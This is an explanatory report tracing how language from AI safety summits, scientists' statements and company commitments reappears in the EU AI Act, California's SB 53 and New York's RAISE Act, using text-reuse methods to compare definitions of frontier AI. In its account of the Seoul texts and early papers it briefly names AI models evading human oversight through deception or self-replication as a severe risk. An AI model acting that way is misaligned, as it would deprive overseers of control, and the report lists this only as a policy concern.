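# How the language of AI summits and scientists' statements reached later laws and company policies

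## The summit texts, the scientists' statements and the rules that followed

Between 2023 and 2025, governments, AI companies and groups of scientists signed non-binding texts on the risks of the most capable AI models. Many of these texts came out of international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Over roughly the same years, the European Union adopted its AI Act, California and New York passed laws regulating developers of the most advanced models, and large AI companies published policies for handling severe risks. The signed texts share some words and ideas with these laws and policies, including the term "frontier AI" and the idea of a threshold beyond which a model is too dangerous to release.

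It is much easier to establish whether and where the language of the summits and the scientists reappeared in later laws and policies than whether the earlier texts caused the later wording. Two documents can share a phrase because one drafter copied the other, because both copied an older source, or because the same people worked on both.

### What governments and companies signed at Bletchley and Seoul

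The UK government hosted the first summit. According to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the Bletchley Declaration was agreed on 1 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed it, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed, in their history of British AI policy, *From Turing to Tomorrow*.

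Much of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) concerns AI in general, including its use in housing, health and education, but the passages that matter for later rules are about the "frontier". The signatories use that word for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and for some narrow systems, built for one kind of task, that could cause harm. They resolve to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop "respective risk-based policies", and to meet again in 2024. They ask rather little of companies. They say developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and they "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities.

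Governments produced three more texts at the Seoul summit, all of which appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration. They annexed a Statement of Intent on AI safety science, which sets out an ambition to form an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models and study their risks. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China took part in the talks but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the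 Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list, while Mexico appears for the first time.

The Ministerial Statement is the most specific of the three. The ministers named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks: giving meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or self-replication. They also signed a plan to collaborate on identifying risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France. The UK government's press release overstated this plan, announcing that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

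On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the fourth Seoul text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (or Seoul commitments). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the French summit, and made eight pledges on how to handle those risks. The definition of frontier AI closely follows Bletchley's but leaves out narrow systems. In February 2025 the UK government added more organisations to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that these were Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax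 and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20.

None of these texts is legally binding. The government texts are declarations of intent, with no penalties and no body to enforce them. The companies called their pledges "voluntary commitments" and reserved the right to change their approach, provided they explained the change in public.

### The scientists' statements

Researchers were also issuing joint texts. The best known is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It places the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Others include *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (October 2023); the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began the same month; and the 2025 Singapore Consensus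 on research priorities. These texts have even less formal standing than the summit texts, because no one who signed them spoke for a government or promised any specific action.

At the Bletchley summit, governments backed an expert assessment of what researchers know about advanced AI, later named the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, where ministers noted it in their statement. The report does not call for particular policies.

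### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every EU member state. Most of it deals with particular uses of AI, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Lawmakers defined these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

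The Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most advanced models and others of equivalent impact. These providers must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against theft and attack. This part of the Act deals with largely the same subjects as the summits.

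The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how to meet those duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), published with the final text on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, as it was in Seoul, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance some other way. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show compliance, and the Commission may count its commitments in its favour when setting a fine.

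Kroet (2025) reported some 26 early signatories to the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists eight of the 16 original Seoul companies as signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A ninth, xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not listed. The two sets of signatories overlap heavily among Western developers, which is one reason to be careful about treating the code and the Seoul commitments as independent.

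An EU law also contains recitals, the numbered paragraphs before its articles in which lawmakers explain their reasons. Courts and officials can use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Borrowed language may appear in either the recitals or the articles. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, for example, says that "international approaches" had drawn attention to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration also contains that last phrase. A provider can violate the articles that recital 110 helps to explain, but not the recital itself.

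### US state laws and company frameworks

The United States has no federal counterpart to these rules, and the states acted first. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A milder successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency.

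The enacted text of *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, roughly defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report serious safety incidents and may not silence whistleblowers.

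New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 in a weaker form than the legislature had passed, after pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the resulting law closely follows California's in many respects but has a few important differences. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

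Some companies had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, where companies pledged to write them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the summit. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary on the Seoul text, summarized it as companies promising to make "responsible scaling policies", Anthropic's own term. California's legislators described published frameworks as an existing industry best practice in the opening findings of SB 53, and gave uneven reporting as a reason to make them mandatory.

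### Compute and the three kinds of threshold

All these texts need a way to pick out the models they cover and a way to decide when one of those models is too risky. The word "threshold" refers to both, which causes a good deal of confusion.

The EU and California both use training compute to help identify the models their rules cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a rough proxy for the model's ability, and developers can estimate it in advance. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations or more (a one followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to carry systemic risk. The European Commission estimated that such a training run would cost tens of millions of euros. California's definition of a frontier model requires more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations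 would therefore fall under the EU's presumption but outside California's definition.

The summit definition of frontier AI changes with the technology and sets no numerical threshold, so a model that qualified in 2023 may not qualify two years later. EU lawmakers combined a changing standard with a numerical threshold. In *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, they tied systemic risk mainly to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, treated compute as one approximation of capability, and called for adjusting the compute threshold over time.

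A capability threshold is a specified ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, that triggers further assessment or safeguards. A risk threshold is a level of risk that a developer or government will not accept without further safeguards. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, since a dangerous ability behind strong protections may cause little harm, but risk is far harder to measure. In Seoul the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They could define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment context, so a company could keep its promise about risk by publishing a list of capabilities.

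### Which texts could have influenced which

The table lists the main texts in chronological order. Its last column gives earlier documents that the drafters could have used, but a listing there doesn't show that they did. The table starts before the Bletchley summit because some of the vocabulary was already in use. In July 2023, for instance, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

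| Date | Text or event | Earlier texts available to the drafters |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk | Outside the period |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Center for AI Safety's statement |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first safety framework | White House commitments |
| October 2023 | *Managing AI Risks*; first International Dialogues statement | White House commitments, Anthropic's framework |
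| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | All of the above |
| December 2023 | Political agreement on the AI Act; OpenAI's framework | Bletchley Declaration |
| 13 March 2024 | European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act | Bletchley Declaration, two company frameworks |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves the AI Act | Text already set by Parliament's position |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, Statement of Intent and Seoul commitments | Bletchley Declaration, three company frameworks, AI Act |
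| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | The same, plus the Seoul texts of the day before |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | No new text |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | No new text |
| February 2025 | Four more companies join the Seoul commitments; Paris summit | Seoul texts |
| 10 July 2025 | EU code of practice | AI Act, Seoul texts, company frameworks |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models begin | No new text |
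| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 | SB 1047, Seoul texts, company frameworks, EU code |
| 19 December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, first signed version | SB 53 and its sources |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | All earlier summit texts |
| 27 March 2026 | Amended RAISE Act | SB 53 in force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission begins enforcing the rules for general-purpose models | No new text |

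The EU AI Act cannot have borrowed from the Seoul commitments, however similar the two may look. Parliament adopted its position on the Act on 13 March 2024, according to the preamble of the EU AI Act (2024), almost ten weeks before the commitments became public on 21 May. The Council of the EU's *AI Act* (2024), a press release, announced the Council's final approval of the law that same day. The Act could have influenced the commitments, and the EU was itself a party to the Seoul Declaration. The Bletchley Declaration came more than four months before Parliament's vote, early enough that it could have influenced the Act.

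The code of practice, by contrast, was finished almost fourteen months after Seoul. By then at least three company frameworks had been public for more than a year, and the code's drafters could have taken the same idea from any of them. SB 53 came later still, when its drafters had even more possible sources. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, cannot have begun with the Seoul commitments, because State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the summit.

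## How borrowed wording is detected and measured

Political scientists have adapted tools from plagiarism detection and genetics to trace which bills borrowed from which. These tools count or align shared words, so they work well on copied text, badly on paraphrase and not at all on translation. A search for summit language in later laws therefore also has to look for resemblances other than shared words.

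### Verbatim, definitional and structural matches

A verbatim match is the same distinctive run of words in two texts, such as "alignment with human intent" in the Bletchley Declaration and recital 110 of the EU AI Act.

Two texts have a definitional match when they define something by the same test, even if the wording differs. For example, a law covering models that "match or exceed" the best existing ones would match a law covering models "at least as capable as the state of the art", though the two phrases share few words. By contrast, California's SB 53 shares the word "frontier" with the summit texts but defines it differently, using a compute threshold.

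A structural match is the same set of duties, linked in the same way but worded differently. The companies in Seoul promised to set risk thresholds, check whether a model crosses them, explain how safeguards will keep risk below them, and hold the model back if the safeguards can't. A law that linked the same four duties would match the Seoul commitments structurally even if it never used the word "threshold". A duty to test models would not be enough on its own, since safety rules for many kinds of products require testing.

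Software finds verbatim matches reliably. Definitional matches often escape it, and structural matches usually take a human reader.

### Counting shared word sequences

The simplest method cuts each text into overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words. "Highly capable general-purpose AI models" contains three three-word sequences, which start at "highly", "capable" and "general-purpose" (counting the hyphenated term as one word). If A is the set of distinct sequences in one text and B the set in the other, their Jaccard similarity is

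J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct word sequences that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. It ranges from 0 (no sequences in common) to 1 (identical sets of sequences).

Researchers count shared sequences of words because any two documents about AI safety will have many single words in common. Unrelated texts often share three-word sequences by accident but rarely share ten-word ones. Searching only for ten-word sequences can miss copying, however, because an editor who changed every tenth word of a law would leave no ten-word sequence intact.

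Jaccard similarity also falls when one text is much longer than the other. A hundred-page law with one sentence copied from a summit text would score close to zero. Researchers therefore compare short passages or search the longer document for the copied passage.

### Aligning two passages

The Smith–Waterman algorithm finds the stretches of two texts that resemble each other most and ignores the text around them. Biologists have used it since 1981 to compare genetic sequences, and *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) adapted it to bills in the US Congress.

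It goes through the texts character by character and keeps a running score. In the version that Wilkerson and colleagues used, a matching character earns 2 points and a mismatch costs 1. Where one text contains words that the other lacks, the algorithm can skip over them by opening a gap, which costs 5 points plus half a point for each character skipped. The program fills in a table using the rule

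H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + W(Xᵢ, Yⱼ), E(i, j), F(i, j) }

Here H(i, j) is the best score for any alignment that ends at character i of text X and character j of text Y. W is the score for comparing those two characters, and E and F are the best scores for alignments that end in a gap in one text or the other. Because the score can't fall below zero, the algorithm can drop a failing alignment and start again, so unrelated text before a copied passage doesn't lower that passage's score. Once the table is full, the program finds the highest score and traces the path from there back to a zero. That path marks the beginning and end of the matching passage.

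Wilkerson and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring employers to provide break time for breastfeeding mothers. It appeared in a Senate bill of June 2009 that never left committee, and later in the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare). In one place the Act adds "of 1938" to the name of an older law. Those eight characters, counting a space, subtract 5 + (8 × 0.5) = 9 points from the score, but the next five matching characters add back more than that. The matching passages cover only 59% and 55% of the two sections, so the two would have looked rather different in a comparison of whole sections.

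### What the method found in Congress

Wilkerson and colleagues applied the algorithm to every version of every bill introduced in the Congress of 2009–2010. They split 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills into 119,704 distinct sections, which can form about 7.2 billion pairs. To make the job manageable, they aligned only the roughly 1.6 million pairs that had at least five ten-word sequences in common.

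Two passages can score high without sharing anything of substance. Annotators read 3,400 alignments involving the Affordable Care Act and judged whether each contained the same "policy idea", meaning a grant of legal authority over what governments, companies or citizens may do. Only about 16% did. The largest group was boilerplate, the standard language that legislators use to order a report or set up a commission. Wilkerson and colleagues trained a program to remove boilerplate, then looked for a score to separate shared ideas from the rest. A cut-off of 1,046 points caught 97% of the shared ideas, but about a third of the alignments it flagged were false alarms. Most of these were boilerplate the filter had missed, and the researchers improved the filter before running the full analysis.

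Of the Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law. Every Republican in Congress opposed the Act, yet Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching House bills and 22% of the matching Senate bills. The pattern held for other laws. Republicans sponsored 8.7% of the non-minor bills that passed in that Congress, but in each chamber they sponsored more than 20% of the bills whose ideas appeared in later laws.

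Tracing only the successful bill would have missed most of these predecessors. Even so, Wilkerson and colleagues warn that text reuse methods "cannot establish causality", and they relied on context to argue for influence in particular cases. They had unusually good evidence for the break-time rule, because Representative Carolyn Maloney said publicly that the provision came from one of the earlier bills, which she had sponsored.

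### Copying between states and in AI policy

*Text as Policy* applied the same general approach to bills from US state legislatures and checked the results against three outside tests. More recently, Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Much of the similarity was between bills from the same state, where legislators reintroduced old bills in a new session or filed near-duplicates in the same one. Kim found only limited reuse between states across sessions, and concluded that similar text often reflects legislative routine and political signalling more than direct diffusion. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper, covered the same years and a similar number of bills. It also found that copying between states was rare and consisted mostly of definitions,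 so definitions are a sensible place to look for borrowed summit language.

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, by Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), searched 1,804 state and federal AI bills for language from three suspected sources. The bills were introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, and the sources were model bills, templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. A program compared sentences of at least ten words by counting the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. The paper called a bill highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80% or better. Twelve bills were highly similar to a template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, nine to one that the software company Workday reportedly promoted, and four to one from the American Legislative Exchange Council.

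The choice of cut-off affected the results. A Connecticut bill that journalists had earlier linked to the Workday template fell below the cut-off, while an Oklahoma bill they had not identified met it. Four of the twelve bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee template date from 2023, but the committee didn't release the template until December of that year. The template may have borrowed from some of these bills, or both may have drawn on an older source.

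The direction of borrowing is clear for the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, because *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026), the same team's summary of its work, identifies the Lawyers' Committee template as the bill's explicit foundation. The sentence-by-sentence comparison also showed that the template's part on data security did not carry over to the bill. Such comparisons can therefore help to find clauses that drafters dropped as well as those they kept.

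School guidance on AI is the clearest case of a common source. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, examined documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. The states cited one another 61 times but acknowledged taking something specific in only eight of those cases. Much of the copied text came from TeachAI, a non-profit. Wyoming used its template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it, so someone who compared only Wyoming's guidance with Utah's might have concluded that one state had copied the other. Memon and colleagues counted 6,239 ten-word phrases shared between the state documents and TeachAI's guidance. The number of copied passages is much smaller, because the phrases overlap and a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them.

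These studies give a rough idea of how much copying to expect and how easily a match can point to the wrong source, but none of them traces language from the summits into law.

### Why a rare phrase counts for more

A shared phrase is stronger evidence of copying when few documents contain it. If half of all AI policy documents contained the phrase "risk-based approach", a drafter who copied from one of them would probably reproduce it, but a drafter who had never seen that document would still have an even chance of using it. Finding the phrase in a later law would therefore at most double the odds that the drafter had copied. If only one document in a thousand contained the phrase, finding it would multiply the odds by up to a thousand.

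These numbers are only illustrative, but regulators did use "risk-based approach" in other fields, such as the fight against money laundering, long before AI laws existed. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) points out that documents on AI also draw on a limited vocabulary. Some overlap is therefore inevitable. Wilkerson and colleagues dealt with the problem by discarding any ten-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in their collection.

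A long shared passage can suggest borrowing even if its words are ordinary, because the whole sequence can be rare. An odd choice of words can also suggest it. Even a very rare shared phrase only makes coincidence unlikely. It doesn't show that one drafter copied the other, because both may have taken it from a third document. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from outside the texts.

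### Paraphrase and translation

A drafter can adopt an idea without copying any of its wording. "Models that could help terrorists make biological weapons" and "systems offering non-state actors meaningful assistance with pathogens" describe much the same danger, but they share no words, so their Jaccard similarity is zero. Lawyers have good reason to reword a declaration like this, because its vague language may be unenforceable in a statute. Methods based on shared words are therefore most likely to miss borrowed ideas that drafters reworked heavily to make them enforceable.

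Some researchers compare meaning instead. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Researchers then measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Memon and colleagues used this technique alongside their phrase counts and found 88 shared sentences that scored at least 0.98. A cut-off that strict mostly finds near-copies, while a looser one would catch more paraphrase but also more sentences that only discuss the same subject. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of score to measure how strongly a policy focuses on goals such as national security or antitrust. Two policies can get similar scores on this measure even if neither drafter read the other's work.

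Word matching cannot detect wording borrowed through translation. A Korean law could translate the Seoul definition of frontier AI accurately and still share no word sequence with the English. Translating it back might not help much, since the translator could pick different English words. Pham and colleagues left out more than 20 AI bills from Puerto Rico because the bills were in Spanish and their tools handled only English. A search limited to English will understate how far summit language spread, particularly in Asia.

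### Three definitions of frontier AI

The Seoul commitments could have taken their definition of frontier AI from a source earlier than the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event at Bletchley, already defined the term. The government first published it on 25 September 2023 and updated it on 31 October, the day before the declaration. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the summit, uses the same definition word for word.

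The three definitions differ in small ways.

| | UK introduction | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "models" | "models, including foundation models", and some narrow AI | "models or systems" |
| Ability | "can perform a wide variety of tasks" | "could perform a wide variety of tasks" | "can perform a wide variety of tasks" |
| Link to the comparison | "and match or exceed" | "which match or exceed" | "and match or exceed" |
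| Standard of comparison | "today's most advanced models" | "today's most advanced models" | "the most advanced models" |

AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments matches the wording of the older UK introduction on two points where the UK government's official text of the declaration differs. The declaration and the UK introduction both include the word "today's", which the Seoul text omits.

The Jaccard formula gives a more systematic comparison. From "highly" to the last "models", the UK definition contains 23 distinct three-word sequences, Bletchley's contains 40 and Seoul's contains 25. The UK and Seoul definitions share 18 sequences and together contain 30 distinct ones (23 + 25 − 18), so their similarity is 18/30, or 0.60.

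| Pair | Shared sequences | Sequences in either text | Jaccard similarity | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul and UK introduction | 18 | 30 | 0.60 | 16 words |
| Seoul and Bletchley | 13 | 52 | 0.25 | 7 words |
| Bletchley and UK introduction | 16 | 47 | 0.34 | 11 words |

Part of the gap comes from length, because Bletchley's definition includes extra material about foundation models and narrow AI. Deleting that material raises its similarity to Seoul only to 0.37. Another way to allow for length is to measure the share of Seoul's sequences that appear in each earlier text, which is 72% for the UK introduction and 52% for Bletchley.

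Which similarities between the definitions are detected also depends on the method. A search for ten-word sequences would link Seoul's definition to the UK text but miss its resemblance to Bletchley's. The cut-off of 1,046 points that Wilkerson and colleagues set for substantial provisions in congressional bills would miss both. The UK definition is only about 160 characters long, so even a perfect copy would score roughly 320.

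All three texts also contain the slightly awkward phrase "capabilities present in", where most writers would put "capabilities of", so it is very unlikely that anyone wrote these definitions independently. But because all three share the phrase, it can't show which of the two earlier texts the Seoul drafters used. Only the differences can show that, and these are "can" versus "could", "and" versus "which", and the extra material in the Bletchley text.

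The Seoul definition most likely derives from the UK's working definition without passing through the Bletchley declaration. The UK government hosted the Bletchley summit and announced the Seoul commitments jointly with South Korea, so its officials had their own definition to hand on both occasions. Someone editing the Bletchley sentence could have cut the extra material and changed both words without looking at the UK introduction, but it would be something of a coincidence if each edit restored the introduction's older wording.

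Bletchley's additions have precedents in the same introduction. Its glossary describes frontier models as "most often foundation models", and its section on the summit's scope mentions specific narrow AI with potentially dangerous capabilities. The UK introduction therefore looks like a common source for both summit texts. The UK government wrote there that its own definition built on existing ones from civil society and companies.

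## Where the summits got their own vocabulary

The UK government acknowledged that its working definition of frontier AI built on earlier ones from companies and civil society, which date from the spring and summer of 2023. Much of the other language that governments and companies agreed to at Bletchley and Seoul also predates the summits, so lawmakers who later used it could have taken it directly from the older sources.

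### "Frontier AI" from May to September 2023

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, urged developers to test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design. It "loosely" defined the frontier as models with capabilities close to or above the average of the most capable existing models. Because researchers understand novel models less well, the paper also required a frontier model to differ from others in scale, design or mix of abilities, a condition that no summit text kept.

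On 6 July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead defined "frontier AI" by its danger, as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already using it in drafts of the AI Act. They left out narrow models, even ones that design toxic compounds, because they thought more targeted rules would suit these better. The Bletchley signatories later included some narrow models.

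Seven of the July paper's 24 authors had also worked on the May paper, so the two groups that settled on the same word were hardly independent. The July authors also didn't all agree on its meaning. Some preferred to define frontier development as work that pushes at the limits of AI capabilities, because under a definition based on danger, someone has to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. The summit texts adopted a definition closer to this minority view.

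Two weeks later the word appeared in a government document. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made on 21 July. The commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded GPT-4 and every other model already on the market. The companies also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards on "frontier AI safety". Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta later joined.

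The Forum's founding announcement defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and "can perform a wide variety of tasks". The UK introduction, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments all use the odd phrase "capabilities present in", which has a close precedent in this company text from July. Most of the UK's definition has a precedent somewhere in these three sources.

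| UK definition, September 2023 | Earlier wording | Source of the earlier wording |
|---|---|---|
| "highly capable" | "highly capable" | Anderljung and colleagues, July |
| "general-purpose AI models" | "general-purpose models" | Shevlane and colleagues, May |
| "can perform a wide variety of tasks" | Identical | Frontier Model Forum, July |
| "match or exceed" | "close to, or exceeding" | Shevlane and colleagues, May |
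| "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | "the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | Frontier Model Forum, July |

"Highly capable" and "general-purpose" are so common that they are weak evidence of borrowing, but the two matches with the Forum's wording are much harder to explain as coincidence. British officials seem to have taken the Forum's sentence, reversed its clauses and widened it. The Forum's definition covered only models that exceeded existing ones, while "match or exceed" also covers the best models already in use.

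The word "frontier" was new to British policy. Ritchie and colleagues write that as late as July 2022, the government held that regulators should deal with the uses of AI and not the technology itself. In 2023 it set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. It renamed this body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said in a written statement, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name reflected the taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could pose significant "risks to public safety and global security". Anderljung and colleagues had used the same phrase in July 2023, with "severe" in place of "significant".

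The UK Government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the body's first progress report, names Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano as advisers and announces that Divya Siddarth will join on secondment. All three co-wrote the May paper, and Siddarth also co-wrote the July one. Officials may have copied the phrase from the paper or heard it from its authors, but either way it reached the government before the summit.

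### The White House list in the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments open with eight "current best practices" that the companies affirm, followed by eight numbered pledges. The practices follow the headings of the eight White House commitments in the same order. The table below shows the number of words in each practice and in the longest run of words it shares with the matching White House heading. Hyphenated terms count as one word.

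| Practice | Words in Seoul item | Longest shared run | What changed in Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 15 | 5 | "Severe and novel threats" replaced misuse, societal risks and national security |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | No mention of who shares or what |
| Security of model weights | 14 | 14 | Nothing |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 9 | 8 | "Incent" became "incentivize" |
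| Identifying AI-generated content | 16 | 16 | No mention of watermarking or provenance |
| Public reporting on models | 14 | 14 | No mention of societal risks, fairness or bias |
| Research on societal risks | 12 | 7 | No mention of bias, discrimination or privacy |
| Addressing great challenges | 15 | 5 | "Society's" challenges became "the world's" |

In total, 73 of the 99 words in Seoul's list fall within these shared runs. Four of the eight items consist entirely of words from the White House heading, and a fifth differs by one word. The shared wording clearly shows copying, and even without it the identical order would be hard to explain by chance, since eight items can be arranged in 40,320 ways.

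The Seoul drafters could easily have copied the wording of the White House commitments. Nine of the 16 original Seoul companies had already signed them. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the White House fact sheet, lists 20 governments that American officials had consulted on the text, including Britain and South Korea, which later announced the Seoul commitments. The Americans also wanted the White House commitments to complement Britain's planned summit.

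Most of what the Seoul list dropped from the White House headings concerned harms to society. Three of the White House headings mention societal risks, while the Seoul list mentions them only once, in the item on research. The Seoul list also leaves out the detailed paragraphs under each heading, where the companies had promised, for instance, to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks and to whether models could copy themselves, and to offer rewards or contests for finding weaknesses. Nor does the Seoul text include the companies' statement that they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

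"Current best practices" was a generous description. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The 16 were the original seven, eight more that the White House announced in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the only commitment repeated at Seoul without any change or omission, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason not to publish their security arrangements, so some of those zeros probably reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Some of the companies also built few models of their own.

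Wang and colleagues also found that the scope of the White House commitments changed. For the September signatories, officials replaced "current industry frontier" with the company's own most advanced model. A company could therefore have obligations for its next model even if that model was far behind the industry's frontier. The Seoul definition went back to comparing a model with the most advanced models in general.

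### Thresholds and responsible scaling

The White House commitments contain no risk thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model. Those parts of the Seoul text come from an idea known as responsible scaling.

Part of the idea was already in the papers on frontier AI. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test a model at regular intervals during training, and delay or pause training if the results were worrying enough. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the assessed risk to determine whether a company released a model freely, released it with safeguards or kept it back. Neither paper required developers to announce in advance which test result would trigger which safeguard, so a company could see an alarming result and then decide it was acceptable.

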